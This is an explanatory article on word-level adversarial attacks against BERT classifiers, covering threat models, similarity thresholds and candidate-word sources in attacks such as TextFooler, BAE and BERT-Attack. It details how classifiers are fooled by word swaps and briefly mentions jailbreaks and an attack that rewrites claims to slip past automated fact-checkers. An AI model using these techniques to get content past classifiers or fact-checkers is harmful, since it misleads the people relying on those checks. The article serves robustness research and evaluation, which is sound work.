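# Word-Level Adversarial Attacks on Pre-Trained Language Models: The Threat Model and the Semantic Similarity Constraint

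## Text classifiers, BERT and the idea of an adversarial example

A word-level adversarial attack replaces a few words in a text to change the output of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes. The altered text is supposed to keep the original meaning and still read naturally. Researchers use these attacks to test how much a classifier depends on the exact wording of its input. Since 2019 they have mostly attacked BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018, and its close relatives. The classifier under attack is called the target model. Each attack also sets constraints, which are tests the altered text must pass, such as a minimum similarity to the original. An adversarial example is an altered text that meets these constraints and that the target model misclassifies, even though it classified the original correctly.

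Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give an example with one line from a film review: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." A BERT classifier labelled it negative. An attack program changed "film" to "films", and the same classifier labelled the result positive. (The labels in their figure run that way round. The caption has the flip going from positive to negative, presumably a slip, since the original is plainly not praise for the film.)

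One added letter wouldn't change anyone's reading of the review, so the classifier is wrong here. Many published examples are less clear-cut. In another example from the same paper, an attack changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and it is not obvious that a reader would still call the second version negative.

### How BERT becomes a classifier

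A classifier outputs a probability for each class. The probabilities sum to 1, and the label is the class with the highest probability. BERT gave the "hardly memorable" review an 83.9% probability of being negative and the "just memorable" version a 99.8% probability of being positive. Other label flips involve much smaller changes in probability. In a third review, changing "clever bits" to "clever traits" moved the output from 60.8% negative to 56.9% positive, so the original text was already close to the boundary between the classes.

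Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained their model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they had the model fill in blanks in about 3.3 billion words of English from Wikipedia and a corpus of books. They picked 15% of the text's units at random, replaced most of them with a special mask symbol, and adjusted the model's parameters so that it gave a higher probability to the original units. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook chapter *Masked Language Models*, illustrate this with the sentence "lunch was delicious". If "delicious" is picked, the mask symbol replaces it 80% of the time, a random word replaces it 10% of the time ("lunch was gasp"), and it stays unchanged 10% of the time. The last two cases are included because the mask symbol never appears in later use, and a model trained only on masks might make predictions only where one appears.

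The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The model uses the words on both sides of the gap to make its guess. The training text needs no labels, so it is plentiful. A model trained this way is called a masked language model, and some attacks use one to generate replacement words.

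The second stage, fine-tuning, turns the masked language model into a classifier. BERT puts a special classification symbol in front of every text. The last layer's output at that position, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, serves as a summary of the whole text. Fine-tuning adds one new layer, which multiplies this list by a table of weights to get one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, scores of 2 for negative and 0 for positive become probabilities of 88% and 12%.

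Fine-tuning uses labelled examples to adjust all the model's parameters, both the pre-trained ones and those added for the new task. This takes little compute. Every result in the BERT paper took at most an hour to produce from the pre-trained model on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's processors for neural networks. The smaller BERT, which has 110 million parameters, classified 93.5% of sentences correctly on a standard sentiment test.

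Neural networks compute with numbers, so BERT first splits text into tokens and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. Its vocabulary is fixed at 30,000 tokens, with common words kept whole and rarer words split into several pieces. Twelve layers then update each token's vector using all the others, so the same word has a different vector in each context. None of these steps gives spelling any special weight. Two tokens that differ by a single letter start from separate vectors, so a change that looks trivial to a reader may not be small inside the model.

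### Word vectors, sentence vectors and cosine similarity

Attacks use vectors too, but to find words that resemble the original. They mostly rely on an older kind of word vector, which is fixed for each word regardless of context. These vectors are based on the idea that words with similar meanings tend to appear near similar words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, trained such vectors by making each word's vector good at predicting the words around it. The resulting vectors had a regular structure. For example, the vector for "Madrid", minus that for "Spain", plus that for "France", is closer to the vector for "Paris" than to that for any other word.

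Plain counts are enough to show how the comparison works. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, list how often certain words occur near certain others in Wikipedia. If we keep only the counts for "computer" and "pie", three words become points in a plane:

- digital = (1670, 5)
- information = (3325, 5)
- cherry = (2, 442)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

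cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

For "digital" and "information" this gives (1670 × 3325 + 5 × 5) / (1670 × 3325), which is 1.00 to two decimals. For "digital" and "cherry" it gives (1670 × 2 + 5 × 442) / (1670 × 442), or about 0.01. The vector for "information" is twice as long as the one for "digital" because "information" appears more often near "computer", but dividing by the lengths means that only the vectors' directions affect the result.

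"Digital" and "information" in the example are not synonyms, and a cosine near 1 shows only that they occur in similar contexts. Real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions and separate words far better than two counts can, but they still have this problem, especially with opposites. "Good" and "bad" fit into almost all the same sentences, yet swapping one for the other in an attack on a sentiment classifier would not show that the classifier had failed. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart.

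Some papers limit the straight-line distance between word vectors instead of the cosine. Morris and colleagues point out that the two limits are equivalent for vectors of length 1, as counter-fitted vectors usually are, because the squared distance then equals 2 − 2cos(u, v). A minimum cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a maximum distance of about 0.45.

A sentence encoder represents a whole text as a vector, much as word vectors represent single words. Most attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) presents two versions. The more accurate one computes a vector for each word in its context, adds these up and scales the sum for the length of the sentence. The faster one averages the vectors of words and word pairs and passes the average through a further network. Both turn a text of any length into 512 numbers, so two texts can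 be compared by the angle between their vectors, just as two words can. On a benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, the encoder's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.78 for the first version and 0.72 for the second. This is good agreement over varied pairs of sentences, but it does not establish how well the scores match human ratings when two texts differ in a single word.

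### From images to text

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where it rests on a very clean argument. A digital image often stores each colour value in 8 bits and so discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change below that precision. They then showed that one did. Their method computes the gradient, which tells for each pixel value whether raising it would increase the classifier's error, and moves every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

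x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct class, θ the model's parameters, J the error and ε the size of the step. (In work on text, ε usually stands for the lowest similarity score that an attack accepts.) A step of 0.007, about the smallest an 8-bit image can record, changed the output of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. The picture, a panda that the network labels a gibbon, has become the standard illustration of the subject, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it.

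They attribute this to many small changes adding up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight of average size m and sums the results. Adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight raises the sum by ε × m × n. With 100,000 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε of 0.007, the sum rises by 7, although no single value has changed visibly.

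Almost none of this carries over to text. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, attribute this to text being discrete. Adding 0.007 to a pixel's value gives another valid pixel, but changing the vector for "digital" from (1670, 5) to (1670.007, 4.993) gives a point that matches no word. The attacker can substitute the nearest real word, but that will usually be "digital" again, and any other word is much farther away and not in the direction given by the gradient. An attacker with access to the model's internals can still use gradients to find which words matter most, but not to generate their replacements.

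The other difference is that a reader can see every change, since, as Morris and colleagues put it, two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. A small edit also does not guarantee a small change of meaning. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) gives the example of inserting "not", which alters one token and can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The altered picture of the panda clearly still shows a panda because the change is invisible, but someone has to judge whether an altered review still means the same thing. An attack that runs automatically over thousands of texts uses a similarity score in place of that judgement.

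Attacks on text differ in the size of the unit they change. Character-level attacks misspell words or, in Chinese, often swap in characters that sound the same. Readers can usually work out the intended words, but a spell checker can also correct them, as *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog* (2022) notes. Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the whole text, which makes the original meaning harder to preserve. Word-level attacks mostly replace words with supposed synonyms, and papers disagree about whether the results are grammatical. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) describes word-level attacks as respecting the rules of grammar, whereas the 2021 paper on gradient-based attacks lists grammatical errors among their common side effects. The altered texts support the second view. For example, Morris and colleagues print one in which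 "A grating, emaciated flick" becomes "A grates, lanky flick".

### Datasets and measures

Papers in this area reuse the same few datasets. The average lengths below come from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| MR | Sentences from film reviews: positive or negative | 20 |
| AG News | News items: world, sports, business, or science and technology | 43 |
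| Yelp | Customer reviews: positive or negative | 152 |
| IMDB | Longer film reviews: positive or negative | 215 |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs: the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither | 8 |

Replacing one word changes a larger share of a short text than of a long one. One word is an eighth of a typical SNLI sentence but less than half a percent of an IMDB review. In SNLI, changing a single noun can also change the correct answer. If the first sentence mentions a kid in a red hat, "a kid is running" may follow from it while "a girl is running" does not.

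Two of the four measures of an attack's performance are its success rate and after-attack accuracy. The success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. After-attack accuracy is the target model's accuracy once every successful alteration has been applied. Given the model's original accuracy, either measure can be calculated from the other. When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on MR, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. Out of 1,000 reviews, that is 860 correct answers before the attack and 115 after, so the attack flipped 745 of 860, a success rate of 86.6%. Reviews that BERT already had wrong are not counted. (Jin and colleagues word their formula differently, but their published rates fit this calculation.) The attack's own constraints determine what counts as a success, so loosening them can be enough to raise the rate.

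The perturbation rate is the share of words that the attack changed. It was one in ten for "Skip the films" and averaged 16.7% in the MR experiment, or about three words per review. The average on IMDB was lower, at 6.1%, but that is about thirteen replacements in a text of 215 words. The rate counts all words equally, so replacing "not" raises it no more than replacing "film".

A query is one request to the target model for its output. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries per MR sentence and 1,134 per IMDB review. These queries cost little when the model runs on one's own computer, but an attacker targeting someone else's service may have to pay for each one, and a burst of a thousand near-identical reviews is easy to notice.

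## The formal definition of the adversary

Jin and colleagues define an adversarial example by two conditions:

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

Let X be the original text, X_adv the altered text, and F the target model, so that F(X) is the class the model gives to X. Sim takes two texts and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is higher the more alike they are. It is often the cosine similarity of their sentence vectors. The similarity threshold ε is the lowest score the attack accepts. X_adv is an adversarial example if F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X, X_adv) ≥ ε. For example, BERT gave "Skip the film" and "Skip the films" different classes, so the second text is an adversarial example if the pair also scores at least ε.

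The formula omits the assumption that the target model classified X correctly before the attack. If the model mistakes a negative review for a positive one, an attack that changes the output corrects the mistake, yet it succeeds under the formula. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, rule this out by defining adversarial examples only for correctly classified inputs.

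*Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) instead compares the new output with the true class y, and requires f(x′) ≠ y. Correcting the model's mistake no longer counts as a success, but a text that the model already gets wrong now meets both conditions unchanged, because every text is perfectly similar to itself. BERT misclassified 14% of the MR film reviews in Jin and colleagues' experiment, so an attacker could meet both conditions on those reviews without changing a word. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this the test set attack, and note that it works against every defence they surveyed unless the rules forbid it. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) avoids both problems by requiring F\*(x) = F(x) ≠ F(x_adv), where F\* is an oracle, an imaginary classifier that is always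 right.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and means

The formula describes the result of an attack. In computer security, a threat model also covers what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, as in the formula above, while a targeted attack needs a specific wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. The two are the same when there are only two classes. In AG News, which has four, getting a sports story labeled as business is a success for an untargeted attacker but not for one who wanted it labeled as world news. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a model can't really be more robust to untargeted attacks than to targeted ones. Gilmer and colleagues found work on images that reported such a result, which they take as a sign that the test was incomplete, for instance because its search got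 stuck.

The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. NIST says the main reason to study such a strong attacker is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and may, for example, know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

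Black-box attackers differ in how much of the model's output they can see. With score-based access, they see the class probabilities. With hard-label access, which NIST calls decision-based, they see only the predicted class. Jin and colleagues assume score-based access, which makes the attack considerably easier. If replacing one word lowers the probability of "negative" from 84% to 70%, the attacker knows that the change was useful and can build on it, whereas a hard-label attacker would see "negative" both times.

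Query budgets vary widely. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) allows 200 queries per text when the attack produces training data and 2,000 when it serves as a test. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) allows 10, with hard-label access. The budget also affects which method is best. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared several methods of attacking BERT on Yelp reviews under the same constraints. One that replaces words in order of importance succeeded on 33.7% of the reviews with 189 queries on average. Another, which repeatedly recombines a population of 60 altered texts, succeeded on 47.2% but needed 20,279 queries, so an attacker who pays for each query might prefer the first method.

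The last component is the set of permitted edits. A word-level attacker may only replace words one for one, often up to a maximum share of the text. The 2021 paper on adversarial training sets this maximum at 10%, while BERT-Attack, one of the attacks that Hauser and colleagues examined, may replace 40%. One-for-one replacement covers only a small part of how people can vary their language. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) notes that a model may handle every one-for-one variant of "the movie was good", including "the film was nice", and still fail on "an enjoyable thriller".

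### Four families of constraints

Morris and colleagues generalize the definition. A goal function G(F, x_adv) is true when the attack has achieved its goal. Each constraint C₁ to Cₙ is a yes-or-no test that compares the altered text with the original. An attack on a correctly classified input succeeds if G is true and every constraint is satisfied. Jin and colleagues' definition is the case with a single constraint, Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε. *TextAttack* (2020) presents a software framework that builds attacks from a goal function, constraints, a transformation that generates the possible edits, and a search method that chooses among them.

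Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four families. To illustrate each family, they alter the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" from Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 to violate that type of constraint.

| Family | Requirement | Version that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The grammar stays correct | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
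| Overlap | Few characters change | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text appears unmodified | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

A text can pass three of these tests and fail the other. The line with "winter's" is grammatical, differs from the original in one word and would look normal to anyone who doesn't know the sonnet, but it means something else. The line with "gonna" keeps the meaning, but that word was first recorded in 1806, so a reader may suspect that someone has changed Shakespeare's line.

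The appropriate constraints depend on the attack's purpose. Someone disguising a plagiarised paper has to keep it grammatical, while someone uploading an illegal copy of a PDF may only need to preserve its meaning, since the people who download it may know it was altered and not care. Non-suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a kindergartner's homework may look odd in an academic paper. Morris and colleagues classify synonym-substitution attacks, including TextFooler, as aiming to satisfy all four families of constraints.

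Jin and colleagues say that people should classify the altered text as before and find it natural, grammatical and the same in meaning. Their formula represents these requirements only with a similarity function, Sim, and a minimum similarity, ε, and it doesn't specify either one. According to Hauser and colleagues, BERT-Attack accepts a sentence similarity of 0.2, while BAE, a similar attack, requires 0.936. Both values fit the definition, although they describe very different adversaries.

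### Similarity in place of the correct label

A test of a classifier requires that the correct answer stay the same when the text is altered. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) includes this requirement in its definition, under which the model's output must differ from y while human judgement of the altered text must still be y. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, use an oracle O to express the attacker's aim as f(x̃) ≠ O(x̃), meaning that the model's answer for the altered text x̃ differs from the correct answer for x̃.

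The nearest thing to an oracle is a person, and nobody can ask a person about every text that an attack tries. In some fields this doesn't matter, because the correct label is known in advance. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) gives the example of malware, which is still malware after its author has disguised it. For text, researchers infer from a high similarity score that the meaning is unchanged, and from the unchanged meaning that the label is unchanged too. Yoo and colleagues list the unchanged label as an assumption.

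An altered text is label-preserving if human readers still give it the original class, and meaning-preserving if they agree that the changes leave the meaning intact.

Replacing a single word can change a sentence's meaning even when the similarity is high, as *HotFlip* (2017) illustrates with "good" and "bad". *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) notes that "cheap" and "pricey" have high similarity. Jin and colleagues list a subtler case among the errors of their own method, in which "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running" in the entailment pair about the red hat. The correct label is then neutral, so a model that outputs "neutral" is right, yet its output counts as a successful attack.

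For some tasks, even a perfect measure of meaning could not ensure that an altered text keeps its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" may preserve a passage's meaning, but it can change the correct label from Modern to Early Modern.

A word substitution can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label, especially in sentiment classification. Suppose an attack changed the review from "buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "buy the philip glass soundtrack poster". The advice would be different, but the reviewer would still be telling people to skip the film. If the classifier then labeled the review "positive", that would be a real mistake, and a strict limit on similarity could keep the attack from finding it. Chen and colleagues describe an entailment pair where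 even replacing a word with its opposite leaves the label unchanged. The first sentence is "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", and the second says that we should have some outdoor activities. Replacing "great" with "bad" makes the first sentence odd, but the second still follows from it.

Sim can accept texts whose correct label has changed, which makes the target model look worse than it is. It can also reject fair tests that the model would have failed. When Sim accepts a text it should have rejected, *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attributes the flaw to the similarity model, not the classifier.

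Raising the threshold ε excludes more texts whose correct label has changed, but no threshold can separate these from label-preserving texts if any of them scores higher than a label-preserving one. Suppose a label-preserving alteration scores 0.90 and a label-changing one scores 0.95. A threshold of 0.85 accepts both, 0.92 accepts only the label-changing one, and 0.97 rejects both. Chen and colleagues call this distance-oracle misalignment, a term they take from work on images.

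They also describe a kind of failure that Jin and colleagues' definition does not cover, in which the output stays the same when it should change. Their BERT model classified the questions "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" as duplicates with 92.2% probability. After the attack replaced "difference" with "sameness" in the first question, the model still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% probability. They call such cases obstinate and the usual adversarial examples fickle. The condition f(x̃) ≠ O(x̃) covers both.

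An altered text may also no longer have a correct label. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska allow for this by letting their oracle return no label. An oracle for the sentiment of film reviews would reject a recipe, whereas an ordinary classifier has to label it positive or negative.

Attacks still use the similarity threshold despite these objections. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) sets a minimum similarity to limit how far its attack may alter a text. Bethany and colleagues, whose attack rewrites whole claims to get them past automatic fact-checkers, also set a minimum, but add yes-or-no checks on whether the core assertion is unchanged and whether the text is coherent. The assertion check tests whether the label is preserved more directly than a similarity score does, because whether a claim is true depends on what it asserts.

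### Why the attacker has to search

A word's candidate set is the set of words an attack may put in its place. Texts in MR average 20 words, and Jin and colleagues start with 50 candidates for each word. If an attack changes exactly five words in a 20-word text, it can pick them in 20! / (5! × 15!) = 15,504 ways, and each choice allows 50⁵ = 312.5 million combinations of replacements. That gives about 4.8 trillion texts before any constraint removes some of them. Trying them all at a thousand queries per second would take over 150 years.

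If the adversary can change any number of words, a text of W words with T candidate replacements each has (T + 1)^W − 1 possible altered versions, as Yoo and colleagues explain. Each word can take one of its T candidates or stay as it is, and subtracting 1 excludes the unaltered text. For 20 words and 50 candidates per word, this comes to about 1.4 × 10³⁴.

BERT interprets every word in the context of all the others, so two replacements that each help the attack on their own may not help together. The attacker therefore can't choose the best replacement for each word separately. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) treats the attack as a search for the best combination of replacements. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) defines the task as choosing a set of replacements,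 at most one per word, that maximises the attack's score. This problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

In practice, attacks don't try every possible substitution. TextFooler averages 166 queries per MR sentence, a tiny fraction of the possibilities. An adversarial example may exist even if TextFooler finds none, so its success rate is a lower bound on how often the model can be fooled under those constraints. The rate can still overstate how often the model is actually wrong if some successes swap words that differ in meaning, such as "kid" and "girl".

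Yoo and colleagues define the search space as all texts that the permitted edits can produce and that pass every constraint. Looser constraints enlarge this space, so readers can't tell from a higher success rate alone whether a new attack has a better search method or just a looser definition of success.

### Stating the rules of the game

Much of this vocabulary comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who wrote mainly about images. They describe adversarial examples as a game between an attacker and a defender, and they want researchers to state its rules in full. The rules include the attacker's goal and knowledge, and who moves first. A defender who moves second can collect the altered inputs and train a new model on them, while one who moves first needs a model that can withstand attacks nobody has seen yet. In Jin and colleagues' main experiments, the defender moves first because the target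 model is fixed before the attack begins.

The rules also include what Gilmer and colleagues call the action space, meaning the inputs that the attacker may use. They distinguish five cases:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that no human can detect. They looked for a real system where an attacker would be bound by this rule and found none.
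- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, as long as the content remains. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to escape automatic detection, and the viewers won't mind.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit anything that seems real to a human, such as a television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant.
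- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. Spammers can write their message from scratch, but it has to advertise the product.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Jin and colleagues' adversary receives a text from a dataset and must preserve its content and make the result look natural. These requirements combine the rules for content-preserving perturbations and non-suspicious inputs. This adversary is more restricted than the pirate, who doesn't need to hide the changes, and the spammer, who doesn't start from a given text. Whether real attackers on text face both restrictions is an empirical question.

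Gilmer and colleagues' main complaint is that researchers rarely asked this kind of question. They counted well over fifty papers on defences that used the same rules, a random starting image and a small numerical limit on the change. Many gave security as their motive, but hardly any discussed a real system at length. Gilmer and colleagues recommend that security papers justify their definition with at least one real system. They cite as a good example a spam filter built to withstand deliberate misspellings because spammers were already using them. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, adds in a footnote that studying small changes can still be useful as basic research into how neural networks behave.

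In classification, limiting how much an attacker may change the input is a rough way to exclude changes that also alter the correct answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, because the correct label is now "dog". They contrast this with jailbreaks, inputs that get a chatbot to produce harmful content. That output is unacceptable whatever the input, so similarity to an original text is irrelevant, and researchers have no comparable bound on what an attacker may do.

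Rando and colleagues describe robustness within such a bound on images as necessary but not sufficient for being robust. For text, it may not even be necessary. If "a girl is running" scores above the threshold, a model that kept its answer for every text within the bound would wrongly answer "entailment" for that sentence.

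## How attacks measure and enforce similarity of meaning

Word-level attacks try to preserve meaning in two steps. They first collect a set of candidate replacements for each word, meant to have roughly the same meaning, and then apply constraints that reject unsuitable ones. Both steps are automated, so what counts as "similar" depends on a dictionary, a set of vectors or a language model.

### Where the candidate words come from

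PWWS, a 2019 attack, takes its candidate substitutes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. PWWS pools the synonyms of all senses, so it can choose one that doesn't fit the sentence. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, illustrate this with the review "I highly recommend it". When "recommend" means expressing a good opinion, its only synonym in WordNet is "commend". When it means pushing for something, the synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". PWWS can therefore turn the review into "I highly urge it".

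Chiang and Lee then sorted 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in AG News items to fool a BERT classifier. They used a program to determine the sense of each original word. By this count, 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word. In one item, PWWS changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos" and replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a statement that a scientist had analyzed a politician's blood. The program will have misjudged some senses, so the exact shares are uncertain.

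TextFooler's candidate replacements for a word are the 50 words whose counter-fitted vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the word's own vector. Counter-fitting, which Mrkšić and colleagues introduced in 2016, starts from ordinary word vectors and lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It adjusts the vectors in small steps, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart, while limiting how far each word moves from its original neighbours to preserve the information already in the vectors.

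Suppose the vectors for "good", "bad" and "great" lie in a plane at 0, 20 and 40 degrees (these numbers are invented). "Bad" is then the nearest neighbour of "good", with a cosine of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for "great". If counter-fitting moves "great" to 10 degrees and "bad" to 90, "great" becomes the nearest neighbour, with a cosine of 0.98, and the cosine for "bad" falls to 0.

A counter-fitted vector is still the same in every sentence, so it can't distinguish between a word's senses. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where the nearest neighbours of "poor" may include "broke".

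Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, gets its candidates from a masked language model. It replaces the word with the mask symbol and takes the model's 50 most probable guesses. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), which introduced a similar attack, argues that such replacements are fluent because the model uses the surrounding words. CLARE, an attack from 2021, accepts every guess with a probability above 0.5%, which gives 42 candidates on average. But a word can fit the sentence and still change its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that the model may suggest "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good".

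Chiang and Lee also used WordNet to check what these candidate sets contain. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in a set of AG News items, they looked up 30 candidates from each source. They ran the masked language model both with the original word hidden and with it visible. The table shows the average number of candidates of each kind.

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
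|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| Masked model, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| Masked model, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitting does keep antonyms out. Chiang and Lee consider most of the words in the last column unrelated to the original word, but they didn't ask human raters, and a word may be a good replacement in a particular sentence even if WordNet doesn't list it as a synonym. Even so, an attack can't rely on the candidate set alone to preserve meaning.

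### The filters

The simplest filter is a list of words that the attack is not allowed to replace. TextAttack, the software framework for building attacks, includes versions of published attacks called recipes, and its TextFooler recipe copies the list from the original code. Besides words like "the" and "of", the list contains "not", "no", "never" and "nothing", so the attack can't reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing one of these. It doesn't contain "hardly", which an attack replaced with "just" in the review "always watchable yet hardly memorable".

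A second filter compares parts of speech. Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word, but TextAttack's recipe also allows nouns and verbs to replace each other. In one of the errors Jin and colleagues report, a noun replaced a verb, and "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". They attribute this to "biking" being both a noun and a verb.

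TextFooler also sets a minimum cosine similarity between the counter-fitted vectors of the original word and its replacement. A word's 50 nearest neighbours can include distant words, which this minimum removes. BERT-Attack and BAE have no such check on word vectors.

Most attacks encode the whole text with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) before and after the replacement, and require the similarity between the two vectors to be at least ε.

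Some attacks check grammar or fluency separately. TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with thresholds set from human judgement, rejects a text if the grammar checker LanguageTool finds new errors in it. However, Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* uses the language model GPT-2 and rejects a replacement if its log-probability is more than 2 below that of the original word, so the new word can be at most e² (about 7.4) times less probable.

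Finally, an attack can cap the share of words it changes. BERT-Attack's team told TextAttack's developers that its 40% cap mainly avoids wasting queries on very hard texts, and that most attacks need only a few changes. The cap therefore isn't really meant to protect the meaning.

### Published thresholds and thresholds in the code

The table below lists the minimum cosine similarities that nine attacks require. Most of the values come from an overview by Chiang and Lee, and the last column shows the values in TextAttack's recipes for four of the attacks. The sentence encoder is USE except in A2T, the attack from the 2021 paper on adversarial training. A2T uses a small model related to BERT that was fine-tuned on human similarity ratings.

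| Attack | Candidates per word | Minimum given by the authors | Minimum in TextAttack's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2018) | 8 counter-fitted neighbours | Word 0.75 | |
| TextBugger (2018) | 5 neighbours among ordinary vectors | Sentence 0.8 | |
| PWWS (2019) | WordNet synonyms | None | None |
| TextFooler (2019) | 50 counter-fitted neighbours | Word 0.7; sentence ε, without a number | Word 0.5; sentence 0.878 |
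| BERT-Attack (2020) | 48 guesses of a masked model | Sentence 0.4 to 0.7 for data like IMDB, 0 to 0.2 for data like MNLI | Sentence 0.2 |
| BAE (2020) | 50 guesses of a masked model | Sentence 0.8 | Sentence 0.936 |
| TFAdjusted (2020) | 50 counter-fitted neighbours | Word 0.9; sentence 0.98 | |
| CLARE (2021) | Guesses with a probability above 0.5% | Sentence 0.7 | |
| A2T (2021) | 20 counter-fitted neighbours or guesses | Word 0.8; sentence 0.9 | |

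Different attacks apply a threshold of 0.5 to different measures of word similarity. The genetic attack, which recombines a population of altered texts, limits the squared distance between word vectors to 0.5, equivalent to a minimum cosine similarity of 0.75 for vectors of length 1. TextFooler uses a much looser limit, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.5.

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the vectors of a word and its replacement. TextAttack's developers concluded from the released code and some tests that the minimum is 0.5. A minimum of 0.7 allows the two vectors to be up to 46 degrees apart, while 0.5 allows 60 degrees. Anyone who rebuilt the attack from the paper alone would therefore get a stricter version than the one used for the published results.

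BERT-Attack's values for sentences come from an email that TextAttack quotes. BERT-Attack used a different threshold for each kind of data (MNLI, like SNLI, consists of short sentence pairs) and applied it only after the attack had finished, discarding texts that scored too low. According to the email, the USE score "is not a golden metric". TextAttack's developers chose a single threshold of 0.2 for all data, arguing that a real attacker couldn't work out the right threshold from the training data. A threshold of 0.2 allows an angle of up to 78 degrees.

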